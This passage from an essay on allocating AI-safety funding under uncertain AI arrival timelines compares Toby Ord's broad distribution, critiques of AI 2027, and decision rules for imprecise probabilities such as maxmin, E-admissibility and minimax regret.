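He applied that last figure to writing a book. It takes about five years to plan, write and publish a book and for it to have some influence. There is only a one in five chance that AI arrives first and the work is wasted, so the project keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risks, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

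This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact probability. If the book would do twice as much good as the best quick project when published before AI arrives, it remains the better choice until the chance of AI arriving first reaches 50%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He adds that work on AI safety and governance is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick work and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

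The 100-unit budget is more sensitive. If the long-horizon programme needs five years, Ord's distribution gives p = 0.2, and the programme beats early-arrival work by 240 units to 160. If it needs twelve years, p is about 0.5, and early-arrival work wins by 250 to 150. A funder using a single "late arrival" bucket would treat these two programmes alike. A broad distribution is also more useful than one value of p because the funder can use it for projects of different lengths.

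### Hedging without fixed shares

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, which means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. This advice follows from the distribution and the stakes without a separate rule, though it can sound like the insurance that defenders of fixed shares want. In the 100-unit example, choosing early-arrival work gains 4 units of good for each unit of money if AI comes early and loses 2 if it comes late, so the tipping point is one third, not one half.

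Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge more against early arrival. People already working on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one, though he is unsure because it is hard to see all their work. He would like them to do more work that takes five years or longer to produce results. He doesn't calculate what percentage of anyone's money should go to each kind of work, and his advice depends on what other people are already funding, which a fixed share would ignore.

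These figures all date from March 2026, and some forecasts have moved since. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defined this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software, a lower threshold than Ord's. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and its forecasters felt somewhat more confident. If similar evidence raised Ord's five-year probability from 20% to 35%, a book would still keep 65% of its value, but the 100-unit budget would switch to early-arrival work.

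### Replies to Ord

In a comment on the Forethought essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed about the broad distribution but thought most people should focus on early arrival anyway. He put the chance of fully automated AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also argued that work does more good if AI comes soon, because fewer people will be working on the problem, less will have changed before the work is needed, and he thought the risk would be higher. He added that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

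A broad distribution is compatible with a strong tilt of this kind. At Ord's five-year figure of p = 0.2, long-horizon work is worth 2.4 per unit. Early-arrival work is worth 0.2v + 0.8, where v is the good it does if AI comes early, so it is worth more only if v exceeds 8, twice the figure in the example. If p were 0.5, v would only have to exceed 2. Ord and Greenblatt can therefore agree that the date is very uncertain and still recommend different work, because they differ about p and leverage.

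People disagree about whether early worlds offer more leverage. Two months before Ord's essay, a research note from Forethought argued that people who cite neglect and the greater risk of AI takeover miss some major considerations on the other side. Greenblatt himself had some sympathy for the view that efforts to make the future better, beyond avoiding catastrophe, have more leverage if AI comes late, but he was very uncertain and did not agree with it at the time.

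Another commenter doubted that preparing for early arrival does little harm if AI comes late. The commenter thought that Anthropic and other companies justify building the most advanced AI by saying it could come soon and they should be at the forefront when it does. If preparing for early arrival did one unit of harm when AI came late, instead of one unit of good, the tipping point in the example would rise from one third to one half.

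One commenter also objected to the distribution itself, because Ord's examples of transformative change could happen years apart. For instance, AI might make half of all people permanently unemployable well before it could take over the world. Ord has accepted that his milestones are vague and could happen at different times. He prefers them to a precise test, such as the automation of remote jobs, because someone using that test would still have to work out how it related to the deadline that matters. This is a reasonable answer for a career plan, but the relevant deadline for a pandemic programme might be when AI changes the risk of pandemics, and Ord's distribution might be years off from that date.

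One critic thought Ord should have narrowed the uncertainty instead of accepting so much of it. A funder could try to narrow it, but defenders of fixed shares would point out that this requires more trust in the models than they have.

### Can a plan do without a forecast?

A funder might hope to avoid the problem by choosing plans that work whatever the date. In a June 2025 critique of the *AI 2027* forecast, titotal found serious faults in the model but declined to build another, since it would probably be shaky too. Instead, titotal recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warned against actions that could backfire badly if the forecast proved wrong.

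An AI governance worker, who wrote the admiring reply to titotal, disagreed with this advice. The writer argued that inaction is also a bet, because someone who stays in their present job is relying on an unstated forecast that staying will turn out well. In the writer's view, people who had acted on early dates had mostly done things like changing careers, saving more or putting off a PhD, and could recover if AI came late. Most other people were doing nothing, which the writer thought was not a robust plan if AI might arrive within their lifetimes.

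The author also doubted that AI governance offers a good compromise between planning for early and late arrival. Someone who expects AI within a few years might immediately go into state policy or ally with the current administration. Someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise in industry or a federal agency. A person who tries to do both may do neither well. If so, the best plan is to commit to one approach, and even rough evidence about the odds and payoffs is valuable for choosing between them.

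This argument is stronger for careers than for budgets. A funder can pay one person to work on state policy and another to build expertise, and the even split in the 100-unit example does 200 units of good regardless of when AI arrives. But if splitting the money wasted half of it, for example because neither programme was large enough to work, the even split would do only 100. Putting everything into early-arrival work would then do at least as well in both scenarios, so the even split would have no advantage.

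Commenters on titotal's post argued about what should replace a bad forecast. Ben West asked which less shoddy models people should use for their decisions. Gregory Lewis replied that the right way to decide under severe uncertainty is still unsettled. If the answer is to build better models, he wrote, titotal's criticism supports using a wide ensemble of them, including some in which progress slows or stops, with very little weight on the *AI 2027* model. Lewis also pointed out that titotal had instead recommended robust plans.

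Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, said he basically agreed with at least one reading of the advice. He thought long timelines were plausible and that people should mostly avoid actions that would backfire badly if AI came late. But he found it hard to see how anyone could follow the advice without at least a vague idea of how likely each outcome was, and titotal had not said how likely AI was by, say, 2030.

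Lifland has a point, because no plan does well in every conceivable future. Someone looking for a robust plan therefore has to decide which futures to ignore, and that is a judgment about probability. That judgment can be very rough, however, so Lifland's argument does not show that a planner needs a full distribution.

A commenter called JWS rejected the idea that a shoddy model is better than none, citing two cases where JWS thought a formal model had made things worse. One was the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. The other was an influential paper on government debt that people had used to argue for austerity in Europe before an Excel error in it came to light. West answered that intuition is also a kind of model and that there is no special reason to trust it.

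Both of them can be right. A bad model does the most damage when people give it all the weight because it looks rigorous, and averaging makes that less likely. Another commenter, Arepo, pointed out that a forecast like *AI 2027* might be good enough to show that people should not dismiss an early date, but not good enough to justify moving a large part of the altruistic economy towards preparing for it. An average can reflect that distinction by giving the forecast a small weight. But if the other models already put p close to one third, even a small weight on a bad model could move the whole budget.

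### The case against a special kind of uncertainty

Some people object to averaging because they think Knightian uncertainty differs from ordinary risk and needs different treatment. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued against this view in a series of posts in 2014. He takes the Bayesian position that people should hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. He considers "Knightian uncertainty" a label for several ordinary limitations of human reasoners.

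One limitation is that people fail to think of the right hypothesis. Soares's example is the chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease within 70 years. He cannot list the surprises that might affect it, but he can ask whether a typical surprise would make a cure more or less likely, and adjust his estimate. If he cannot tell which, he keeps his estimate and expects it to change a lot as he learns more.

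People also cannot find precise credences by introspection. Soares would hate to name the minute by which a particular Tyrannosaurus was 50% likely to have been born, but he would give his best answer if the survival of the world depended on it. He argues that real decisions work the same way, because waiting is also a choice. Someone who can say only that their credence lies in some range should use the average of the credences they think they might properly have.

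Nate Soares's *Knightian uncertainty* (2014) attacks a rule that takes such ranges at face value and judges each option by its lowest expected value in the range. Suppose a tennis match between two very unequal players is already over, and you don't know who won. In a sense, the proper probability that Anabel won is either 0 or 1, so you might use the whole range from 0 to 1. Whichever player you back, that range includes the possibility that she certainly lost, so under the rule you would refuse a bet at a billion to one in your favour, even if you could choose the player.

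This is a good objection to combining that rule with an extremely wide range, but the rule gives no such absurd result with a range of 0.15 to 0.6 for early arrival. Soares's broader argument is a stronger objection to fixed shares. If uncertainty about AI dates is a fact about the funder's knowledge, and not a strange property of the future, it is unclear why the funder should handle it differently from any other uncertainty. A defender of fixed shares can reply that limited knowledge is a good reason for caution, because someone who knows they are bad at estimating something may do better with a simple rule.

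Lewis makes a related argument about how people should state their estimates. If your best guess is 0.37 but you're very unsure of it, he thinks you should still say 0.37, and add how far you would expect it to move if you thought about it for longer. He calls this the resilience of the estimate. Saying "roughly 0.4" loses information and doesn't tell readers how uncertain you are.

Lewis cites studies in which researchers rounded forecasters' predictions after the fact. Sorting the predictions into seven broad bins made even mediocre forecasters' predictions significantly less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly reduced accuracy only for "superforecasters", the people with the best records. Lewis suspects that it makes everyone slightly less accurate and that the studies were too small to detect this. But researchers can run such a test only on questions that have since been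 answered, and nobody has a record of forecasting the arrival of transformative AI.

Lewis would advise the funder with three models to write down 0.345, perhaps with a note that another month of research would probably move it up or down by 0.1. Rounding to 0.3 would send all the money to long-horizon work. The funder could see from the note that more research might be worth paying for. If there is no time for research, Lewis would still advise acting on the unrounded number, which should be very slightly better on average.

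### Weights that are also guesses

The strongest reply to this case is that averaging the models hides the doubt about their weights. The funder gave its three models weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 with no particular basis. Moving 0.05 from the first model to the third lowers p from 0.345 to 0.3225, which shifts the whole budget to long-horizon work. Hardly anyone could justify choosing a weight of 0.3 over one of 0.25. The funder could average over several sets of weights, but it would then need weights for those sets.

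Another problem arises if the right model is not on the list. Marinacci assumes that the list includes it, and acknowledges in a footnote that this ignores the danger that every model is wrong. Soares proposes reserving some credence for possibilities nobody has thought of. Suppose the funder reserves 0.2 for them and scales down the other weights. Then p = 0.276 + 0.2q, where q is the chance that AI comes early if none of the three models is right. So p could be anywhere from 0.276 to 0.476, and it crosses one third when q is about 0.29. The funder therefore has to judge whether AI has more or less than a 29% chance of coming early in scenarios it has not imagined.

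Soares would leave the number unchanged if there were no reason to think that surprises push it either way. The funder would then set q at 0.345, the average of the three models, and early-arrival work would narrowly get the money. But the funder might equally reason that unforeseen problems usually delay large technological changes, and choose a q of 0.2. That gives p = 0.316 and the money goes to the other work, though no real evidence supports either choice of q.

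Defenders of one distribution can reply that no budget avoids such guesses. An even split is the best choice only if p is exactly one third, and a funder has no better evidence for that than for 0.345. They can also point out that small errors near the tipping point do little harm. The serious harm still comes when the guesses are badly wrong. A broad distribution can include that possibility, but once the average favours early-arrival work, the funder spends the whole budget on that work anyway.

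## The case for ranges of probability with an integrated rule

Some decision theorists would object to averaging the funder's models. In their view, if the evidence does not show which model is right, the funder should allow every value of p from 0.15 to 0.6. The funder can still use an integrated rule to choose the whole budget at once.

The philosopher Adam Elga rejects ranges in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), but he gives a good example of their appeal. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then more toothpaste. Nothing seems to favour a 54% probability that the next object is toothpaste over 18% or 91%. Scanty evidence doesn't always have this effect. Hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but a credence close to one half is clearly right.

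Nate Soares attributed the difficulty of naming a single probability to human limitations, such as poor introspection. Defenders of ranges think a perfect reasoner with the same evidence about the bag would be no better able to name one. If they are right, a funder who can't choose between 0.3 and 0.4 for early AI may be responding correctly to the evidence.

### Ellsberg's urn with three colours

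Ellsberg's two-urn problem showed that a common preference fits no single credence. Another of his problems, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses one urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they pick the bet with known chances, which are one third for red and two thirds for blue or yellow.

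Let r, b and y be the credences in the three colours. Preferring red to blue requires r > b. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No numbers satisfy both. Averaging over the possible mixes doesn't help, because it produces another single value of b.

A set of probability distributions can represent what the bettor knows. In every member of the set, the probability of red (r) is 1/3, the probability of blue (b) is somewhere from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow (y) is 2/3 − b. Because b and y always add up to 2/3, a bet on both colours is known to have a 2/3 chance of winning. Two separate ranges for b and y would lose this information.

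Averaging can also create beliefs that nobody held. Suppose one forecaster gives early AI and a severe pandemic a one in three chance each, another gives them two in three each, and both think the events are unrelated. When their probabilities are averaged, each event has a 1/2 chance and the chance of both happening is 5/18. If the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 1/4. The averaged view therefore links AI to pandemics, although neither forecaster did. Someone who favours averaging can reply that the link is reasonable, since a pandemic would be some evidence that the forecaster with the higher numbers was right. Keeping both opinions in a set, without merging them, avoids the question.

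The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that Ellsberg's bettors are applying a rule of thumb from ordinary life rather than reasoning about ranges of probability. The rule is that someone who offers a bet on hidden odds probably knows something the bettor doesn't. A funder planning for transformative AI faces no such opponent, and so on this account has no reason to copy the bettors' caution. If they are right, the case for ranges has to rest on the evidence about AI, as in the toothpaste example, and not on how people bet on urns.

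### Five rules for choosing

A range that includes probabilities both above and below one third does not determine how to divide the budget, so the funder needs a rule. Let P be the set of probabilities in the range, and let EV(x, p) be the expected value of spending x of the budget's 100 units on early-arrival work if the probability of early arrival is p. Then EV(x, p) = 300 − 300p + x(6p − 2).

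Maxmin expected utility judges each plan by its lowest expected value anywhere in the range, and picks the plan for which this is highest:

choose x to maximise [the minimum of EV(x, p) over all p in P].

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. They start from conditions on a person's preferences. Under one of these, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, someone who doesn't care which colour to bet on in the two-colour urn with the unknown mix can toss a fair coin to decide, and then has exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the urn. In the standard theory, this kind of hedging has no value.

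Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences meet certain conditions if and only if the person chooses as if by maxmin over some set of probabilities. The set is derived from the person's preferences, so a funder can't use the theorem to decide whether the evidence about AI supports a range of 0.15 to 0.6 or one of 0.2 to 0.5.

Looking only at the worst case may seem too gloomy. The weighted best-and-worst-case rule adds a number α between 0 and 1, which says how much the worst case counts:

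choose x to maximise α × [minimum of EV(x, p)] + (1 − α) × [maximum of EV(x, p)].

At α = 1 this is maxmin, and at α = 0 only the best case matters.

Both rules ignore everything between the extremes. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses the whole range. It gives each admitted probability a weight μ(p) and passes each expected value through an increasing function φ before averaging:

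choose x to maximise the sum of μ(p) × φ(EV(x, p)) over all p in P.

If φ flattens as it rises, like a square root, a loss in expected value at one p lowers the overall value more than an equal gain at another p raises it. The weights describe how ambiguous the situation is, and the curvature of φ describes how much the person minds that ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, only the average p matters, and the rule gives the same answer as one broad distribution.

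The smooth rule requires weights on the models, which is awkward for a funder who turned to ranges because those weights were guesses. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the rule a newer foundation, for a person who believes that data could reveal the right probability. It is hard to see what data could do that for an event that will happen at most once.

Minimax regret compares each plan with the best one available. At any given p, a plan's regret is the expected value it gives up by not being the best plan for that p. The rule is to

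choose x to minimise [the maximum over p in P of (the highest EV(y, p) of any plan y, minus EV(x, p))].

Maxmin can give a lot of weight to a probability at which every plan does badly, even if the choice between plans hardly matters there. Minimax regret gives no weight to that probability, because no plan would have done much better.

E-admissibility is a permissive rule that can rule plans out but does not rank those that remain. It allows plan x if, for some p in P, no other plan y has EV(y, p) greater than EV(x, p). Maximality is looser and allows x unless a single other plan has a higher expected value at every p in P.

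Suppose the funder has only three plans: all the money on early-arrival work, all of it on long-horizon work, and a mixture that does 190 units of good whenever AI arrives. At every value of p, one of the unmixed plans is worth at least 200, so E-admissibility rules the mixture out. Maximality allows it, because each unmixed plan falls below 190 somewhere in the range. Maxmin requires it, because the unmixed plans could be worth as little as 145 and 120. The funder would then follow a plan that is not the best at any probability in its range. Defenders of maxmin regard this as the point of hedging, but defenders of E-admissibility see it as a mistake.

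Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, shows the same difference with an ordering of the rules by strictness taken from Troffaes's *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (2007). Maximality allows every plan that E-admissibility or maxmin allows, but a plan can pass maxmin and fail E-admissibility.

The three-colour urn also shows how the rules differ. In the table, a winning bet pays 1. The weighted rule uses α = 0.75. The smooth rule uses a square root and puts half the weight on an urn without blue marbles and half on one without yellow. Its scores are converted back to the scale of the other rules.

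| | Red | Blue | Red or yellow | Blue or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weighted best and worst case | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Smooth | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Largest regret within each pair (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Permissive | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Maxmin, the weighted rule and the smooth rule reproduce the usual choices. Minimax regret ranks the two bets in each pair equally, and the permissive rule allows any of the bets. So using a range of probabilities does not by itself commit anyone to disliking ambiguity.

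### The share as an answer

None of these rules asks the funder for a budget share. Besides the payoffs, the funder supplies the following.

| Rule | What the funder supplies |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | The range P |
| Weighted best and worst case | The range P and the number α |
| Smooth | The weights μ and the function φ |
| Minimax regret | The range P |
| Permissive | The range P |

The funder is trying to find the share, x. Even with constant returns, some of the rules divide the 100 units, but the division changes with the payoffs.

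Suppose a pandemic project appears that could absorb the whole budget and would do 8 units of good per unit of money if AI came late. At p = 0.6, the least favourable value in the range, the project is worth 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 per unit of money, compared with 2.8 for early-arrival work. At p = 0.15, the figures are 6.8 and 1.45. The project is better at every probability in the range, so a funder using any of the five rules would give it the whole budget. A funder with a fixed 60/40 split would leave 60 units in early-arrival work.

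A funder could choose φ because it yields a 60/40 split today. But the funder would have to use the same φ when the pandemic project became available, and the allocation would still change.

### Robust decision making

The rules assume that the funder can write down its payoffs and a range for p, which it may be unable to do under deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for such cases. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that policy advice built on predictions often undermines trust and hinders good decisions when everyone is sure to be surprised. He recommends that experts use several models, look for plans that are robust across them, and expect to learn along the way.

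An analyst using the method starts by writing down some complete plans and deciding what would count as failure. For the 100-unit budget, the plans might include the two unmixed ones and a 60/40 split, and failure might mean doing less than 150 units of good. A computer then runs each plan through thousands of futures that differ in when AI arrives, how long the pandemic programme takes, how quickly returns fall and other uncertain factors. The method doesn't require estimates of how likely these futures are.

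The analyst then looks for what a plan's failures have in common. In the original example the 60/40 split never fails, but the computer would also try other payoffs. The split might fail when AI comes late and early-arrival work has by then lost all its value, because the 40 units of long-horizon work do only 120 units of good. The analyst revises the plan to fix the weakness and runs everything again.

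One way to revise a plan is to attach signposts to it, which are observable events that trigger a change agreed in advance. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal to bring these methods into AI governance, illustrates this with the board game Othello. A player tests two strategies over a few billion simulated games. Always flipping the most pieces does abysmally. Keeping as many moves open as possible does reasonably well but tends to fail in the endgame. The player adopts the second strategy anyway and prepares a different one to switch to when the endgame begins.

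A funder could similarly start at 60/40 and move 20 units when a chosen sign of rapid AI progress appeared. But useful signs may be hard to find. According to the proposal, if the people involved keep the relevant information secret, a sign may become visible only when it is already time to act. Toby Ord has the same worry about waiting for the uncertainty over AI arrival dates to clear.

Robust decision making still requires judgments about probability. Once the analyst knows where a plan fails, someone has to judge whether those futures are likely enough to matter. The method makes this easier by giving the probability at which another plan becomes better, which is one third for the choice between the unmixed plans in the original 100-unit budget. But the share of simulated futures in which a plan succeeds is not its probability of success. An analyst who simulates twice as many late arrivals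 will make long-horizon work look better without any new evidence that late arrival is more likely.

The proposal's author knew of nobody using this method for AI governance, but researchers use it for other slow investments. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a 2025 study that applied it to British state support for nuclear programmes. Recent work on AI policy has some of the same aims. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its options open. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends rules that regulators can introduce early, scale up and adapt as conditions change.

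*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to prioritize investments that are valuable across scenarios, and suggests that funders support research that would reduce the uncertainty most relevant to decisions. It also acknowledges that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time. A funder would therefore still have to choose between quick and slow work without reliable probabilities for arrival dates.

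### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that ranges leave no sensible way to act. He offers someone two bets on a proposition H, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The bettor knows about both in advance and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person who cares only about money would refuse both.

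People with a single credence in H never turn down both bets. Bet A is worth taking if their credence is below 0.6, and Bet B if it is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking. But suppose the bettor's range for H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The permissive rule makes each bet optional when it comes up, so the bettor may turn down both. The same could happen with grants. A funder might decline a long-horizon grant in March because AI could come early, decline an early-arrival grant in June because it could come late, and end the year having funded neither.

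The bettor could use the midpoint of the range, 0.45, and would then never refuse both bets. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of using a range, because if the evidence is too vague for a credence of exactly 0.45, it is also too vague to make a ticket that pays $100 if H is true worth exactly $45.

Refusing Bet A might instead change what the bettor should do about Bet B. On one version, each choice narrows the bettor's range of probabilities to fit that choice. Elga objects that someone unsure about the weather would then become confident of rain by putting on a poncho. On another version, the bettor who refuses Bet A forms a plan to accept Bet B and sticks to it. Elga compares this bettor with someone who is offered only Bet B. Both care only about money, have the same beliefs and face the same payoffs, so he can't see why refusing Bet B would be irrational for one and fine for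 the other. He thinks a bare requirement not to break plans is no better than a requirement not to break mirrors.

Elga originally thought that maxmin failed too, but acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that he was wrong. A maxmin bettor who thinks ahead will accept both bets. If they refuse Bet A, they will later refuse Bet B, because its lowest expected value is 25 × 0.1 − 10 = −$7.50, and they will end up with nothing. If they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, whereas the lowest expected value of Bet A alone is 15 − 25 × 0.8 = −$5. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend maxmin against Elga's objection, and Chandler proved that a maxmin bettor accepts at least one of the bets whatever their range of probabilities. The proof assumes that the bettor expects to keep following the rule and to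 remember their choices.

Chandler also proved that E-admissibility and maximality can allow someone to refuse both bets, even if they think ahead. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, accept this and argue that Elga demands too much. They think a rule may reasonably permit refusing both as one option among several.

The problem doesn't arise for a funder that chooses its whole budget at once. That funder can take Bet A, Bet B, both or neither. Taking both beats taking neither by $5 at every probability in the range, so all the rules exclude taking neither. Elga's argument therefore counts against using ranges mainly when people make decisions one at a time, and it is a good reason to make them together where possible. Funders can't always do this, because grant applications arrive throughout the year.

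A commenter named Evan made much the same reply in a forum discussion of *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* and applied it to giving. Someone who worries that economic growth harms the climate and that climate policy harms growth might be unsure whether either cause does good on its own, but could still be confident that some combination of the two is better than doing nothing. Another participant answered that diminishing returns already justify portfolios for people with precise credences. That is true, but it doesn't cover Evan's case, in which each cause offsets the other's possible harm, while the 100-unit budget has no such harms to offset.

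### Paying not to know

Maxmin avoids the problem with Elga's bets but has trouble with free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, with a single credence, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. This is why the funder with three models could expect to gain by finding out which was right. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's result fails for ranges of probability.

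In one example, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it at random. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The overall chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

Suppose the bettor can first find out which urn the coin selected. Whether it is X or Y, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because the urn might hold no black marbles or only black marbles. Learning which urn it is therefore widens the bettor's credence from exactly one half to that whole range, an effect known as dilation. The bet's lowest expected value is now −1, so a maxmin bettor refuses it and gets 0. Knowing this in advance, the bettor would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out.

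Something similar could happen with AI. A funder might learn whether a government had taken over its country's AI companies, but have no idea whether a takeover would bring transformative AI sooner or later. The funder's range of probabilities could then widen whether or not the takeover had happened.

The bettor in the example also reverses their plan. Before hearing about the urn, they can see that the best plan is to listen and then bet whatever they hear, which is worth 1 and costs nothing. After hearing, they won't follow it. Someone who could bind themselves to the plan would have no reason to pay to avoid hearing about the urn. Elga's remark about mirrors applies here too, but funders can bind themselves, for example by signing a five-year grant. They could use an integrated rule to choose a plan, including how to respond to news, and then commit to it.

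Bradley and Steele prefer a permissive rule. They prove that maxmin can require a person to pay to avoid free evidence, while the permissive rule at most allows it. A funder who expects to learn a lot about AI therefore has some reason to distrust maxmin, even though maxmin handles Elga's bets better.

### Where the range ends

Using a range seems to replace one unjustified number with two. The range of 0.15 to 0.6 runs from the lowest to the highest of the estimates from the funder's three models. If a fourth model gave 0.05, the funder would have to extend the range or explain why that model didn't count. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested rating each probability for reliability and ignoring those that score too low, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

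The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that if the evidence doesn't justify a precise probability, it presumably doesn't justify a precise range either, so the funder should have a range of ranges, and so on without end. He would stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief should be as complicated as its purpose requires. A gunner can ignore the moon when working out where a cannonball will land, but someone predicting the tides can't, and neither needs to consider Venus. On this view, a range is worth having if it leads to better decisions than a single number, even if its ends are rough.

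Under some rules, imprecise endpoints of a probability range affect the budget less than an imprecise average does under expected value. Near the tipping point, a change of 0.01 in the average moves all 100 units. Under minimax regret, lowering the top of the range from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the early-arrival share only from 59 units to 48.

The ends of the range also affect how well the funder can learn. The usual method updates each probability in the range separately on new evidence. Suppose something happens that is three times as likely if AI is coming early as if it is coming late. The range of 0.15 to 0.6 becomes roughly 0.35 to 0.82. All of it is now above one third, so every rule favours early-arrival work. But a range of 0 to 1 would stay at 0 to 1, because no evidence short of proof can change a probability of 0 or 1, and updating can still produce every value in between from some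 starting probability. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Susanna Rinard concludes that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief. Her answer would require the funder to use judgment again, to exclude the extremes before it has much evidence.

### When every option is permitted

A more basic problem with the permissive rule is that it permits every division of the 100-unit budget. The funder's range includes p = 1/3, and at that probability every division is worth 200, so all of them are tied for best. Williamson thinks this kind of paralysis shows that the beliefs behind it are defective.

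Defenders of ranges think a range accurately describes someone who has no grounds for a preference. Being undecided is different from being indifferent. With a credence of exactly one third, the funder would be indifferent between the two unmixed plans, so one extra unit of good from either plan would decide the choice. With the range, early-arrival work could be worth over 100 units less than the alternative or 160 units more, so one extra unit would not be enough to decide.

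The funder still has to choose a plan. A participant in the forum discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* accepts maximality, which lets someone choose any option unless a single rival does better under every probability in the set. Isaac Levi, who developed E-admissibility, let people apply further tests to the options it permits, depending on their values. A funder could use E-admissibility to discard plans that no probability in the set supports, then choose from the rest by maxmin or minimax regret. This gives an answer and keeps the cautious second rule from selecting an unsupported plan, though the funder has to justify that rule as well.

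The permissive rule allows any division of the 100 units, including a 60/40 split, so defenders of fixed shares might welcome it. But they would have to give up the split when the outstanding pandemic project appeared, because moving the money would then be better under every probability in the range.

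## How far probabilities for AI arrival can be trusted

The range of 0.15 to 0.6 for the funder's p is invented. A real funder has to decide how wide to make the range and where to put it, which depends on how good the forecasts are. Some forecasters have moved their dates by years within a few months, and many short-term forecasts have already turned out wrong. Forecasts can be poor in different ways that call for different responses.

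A forecast is unstable if it keeps changing, biased if its errors mostly fall on one side, and uninformative if it gets no closer to the truth than a guess that ignores the evidence. A biased forecast can still be informative, just as a clock that is always ten minutes slow lets anyone who knows about the fault work out the time. A forecast can also be stable but uninformative, like the reading on a stopped clock.

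People notice instability most easily, but it is often harmless, because probabilities should change when news arrives. A careful forecaster should avoid predictable changes, since anyone who expects to be more confident next month should be more confident now. This limits how much movement is healthy. If no change is predictable from earlier ones, and the forecaster eventually learns the answer, the squares of all the changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. Someone who starts at 0.3 should therefore expect a total of 0.21. Going from 0.3 to 0.5, back to 0.4 and up to 0.7 gives a total of 0.14, which is unremarkable. Someone who swings between 0.3 and 0.7 five times has a total of 0.8 and is probably overreacting.

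### A curve that reaches infinity

A model's structure can determine the date it predicts almost regardless of the data. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The supporting forecast was for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

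One of the two methods behind that forecast used the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that an AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a human an hour. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025. The forecasters extended the trend from a time horizon of 15 minutes to the one they thought a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose 10 years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.

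Each gave roughly 40% of their probability to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and roughly 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings on the second curve take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This is never more than 10T, however large n is. With the forecasters' central estimate of 4.5 months for T, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. titotal pointed out in June 2025 that this happens wherever the curve starts. A Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median was 2035, presumably because the exponential curve did respond to the change, so the criticism applies mainly to the early peak in the forecast.

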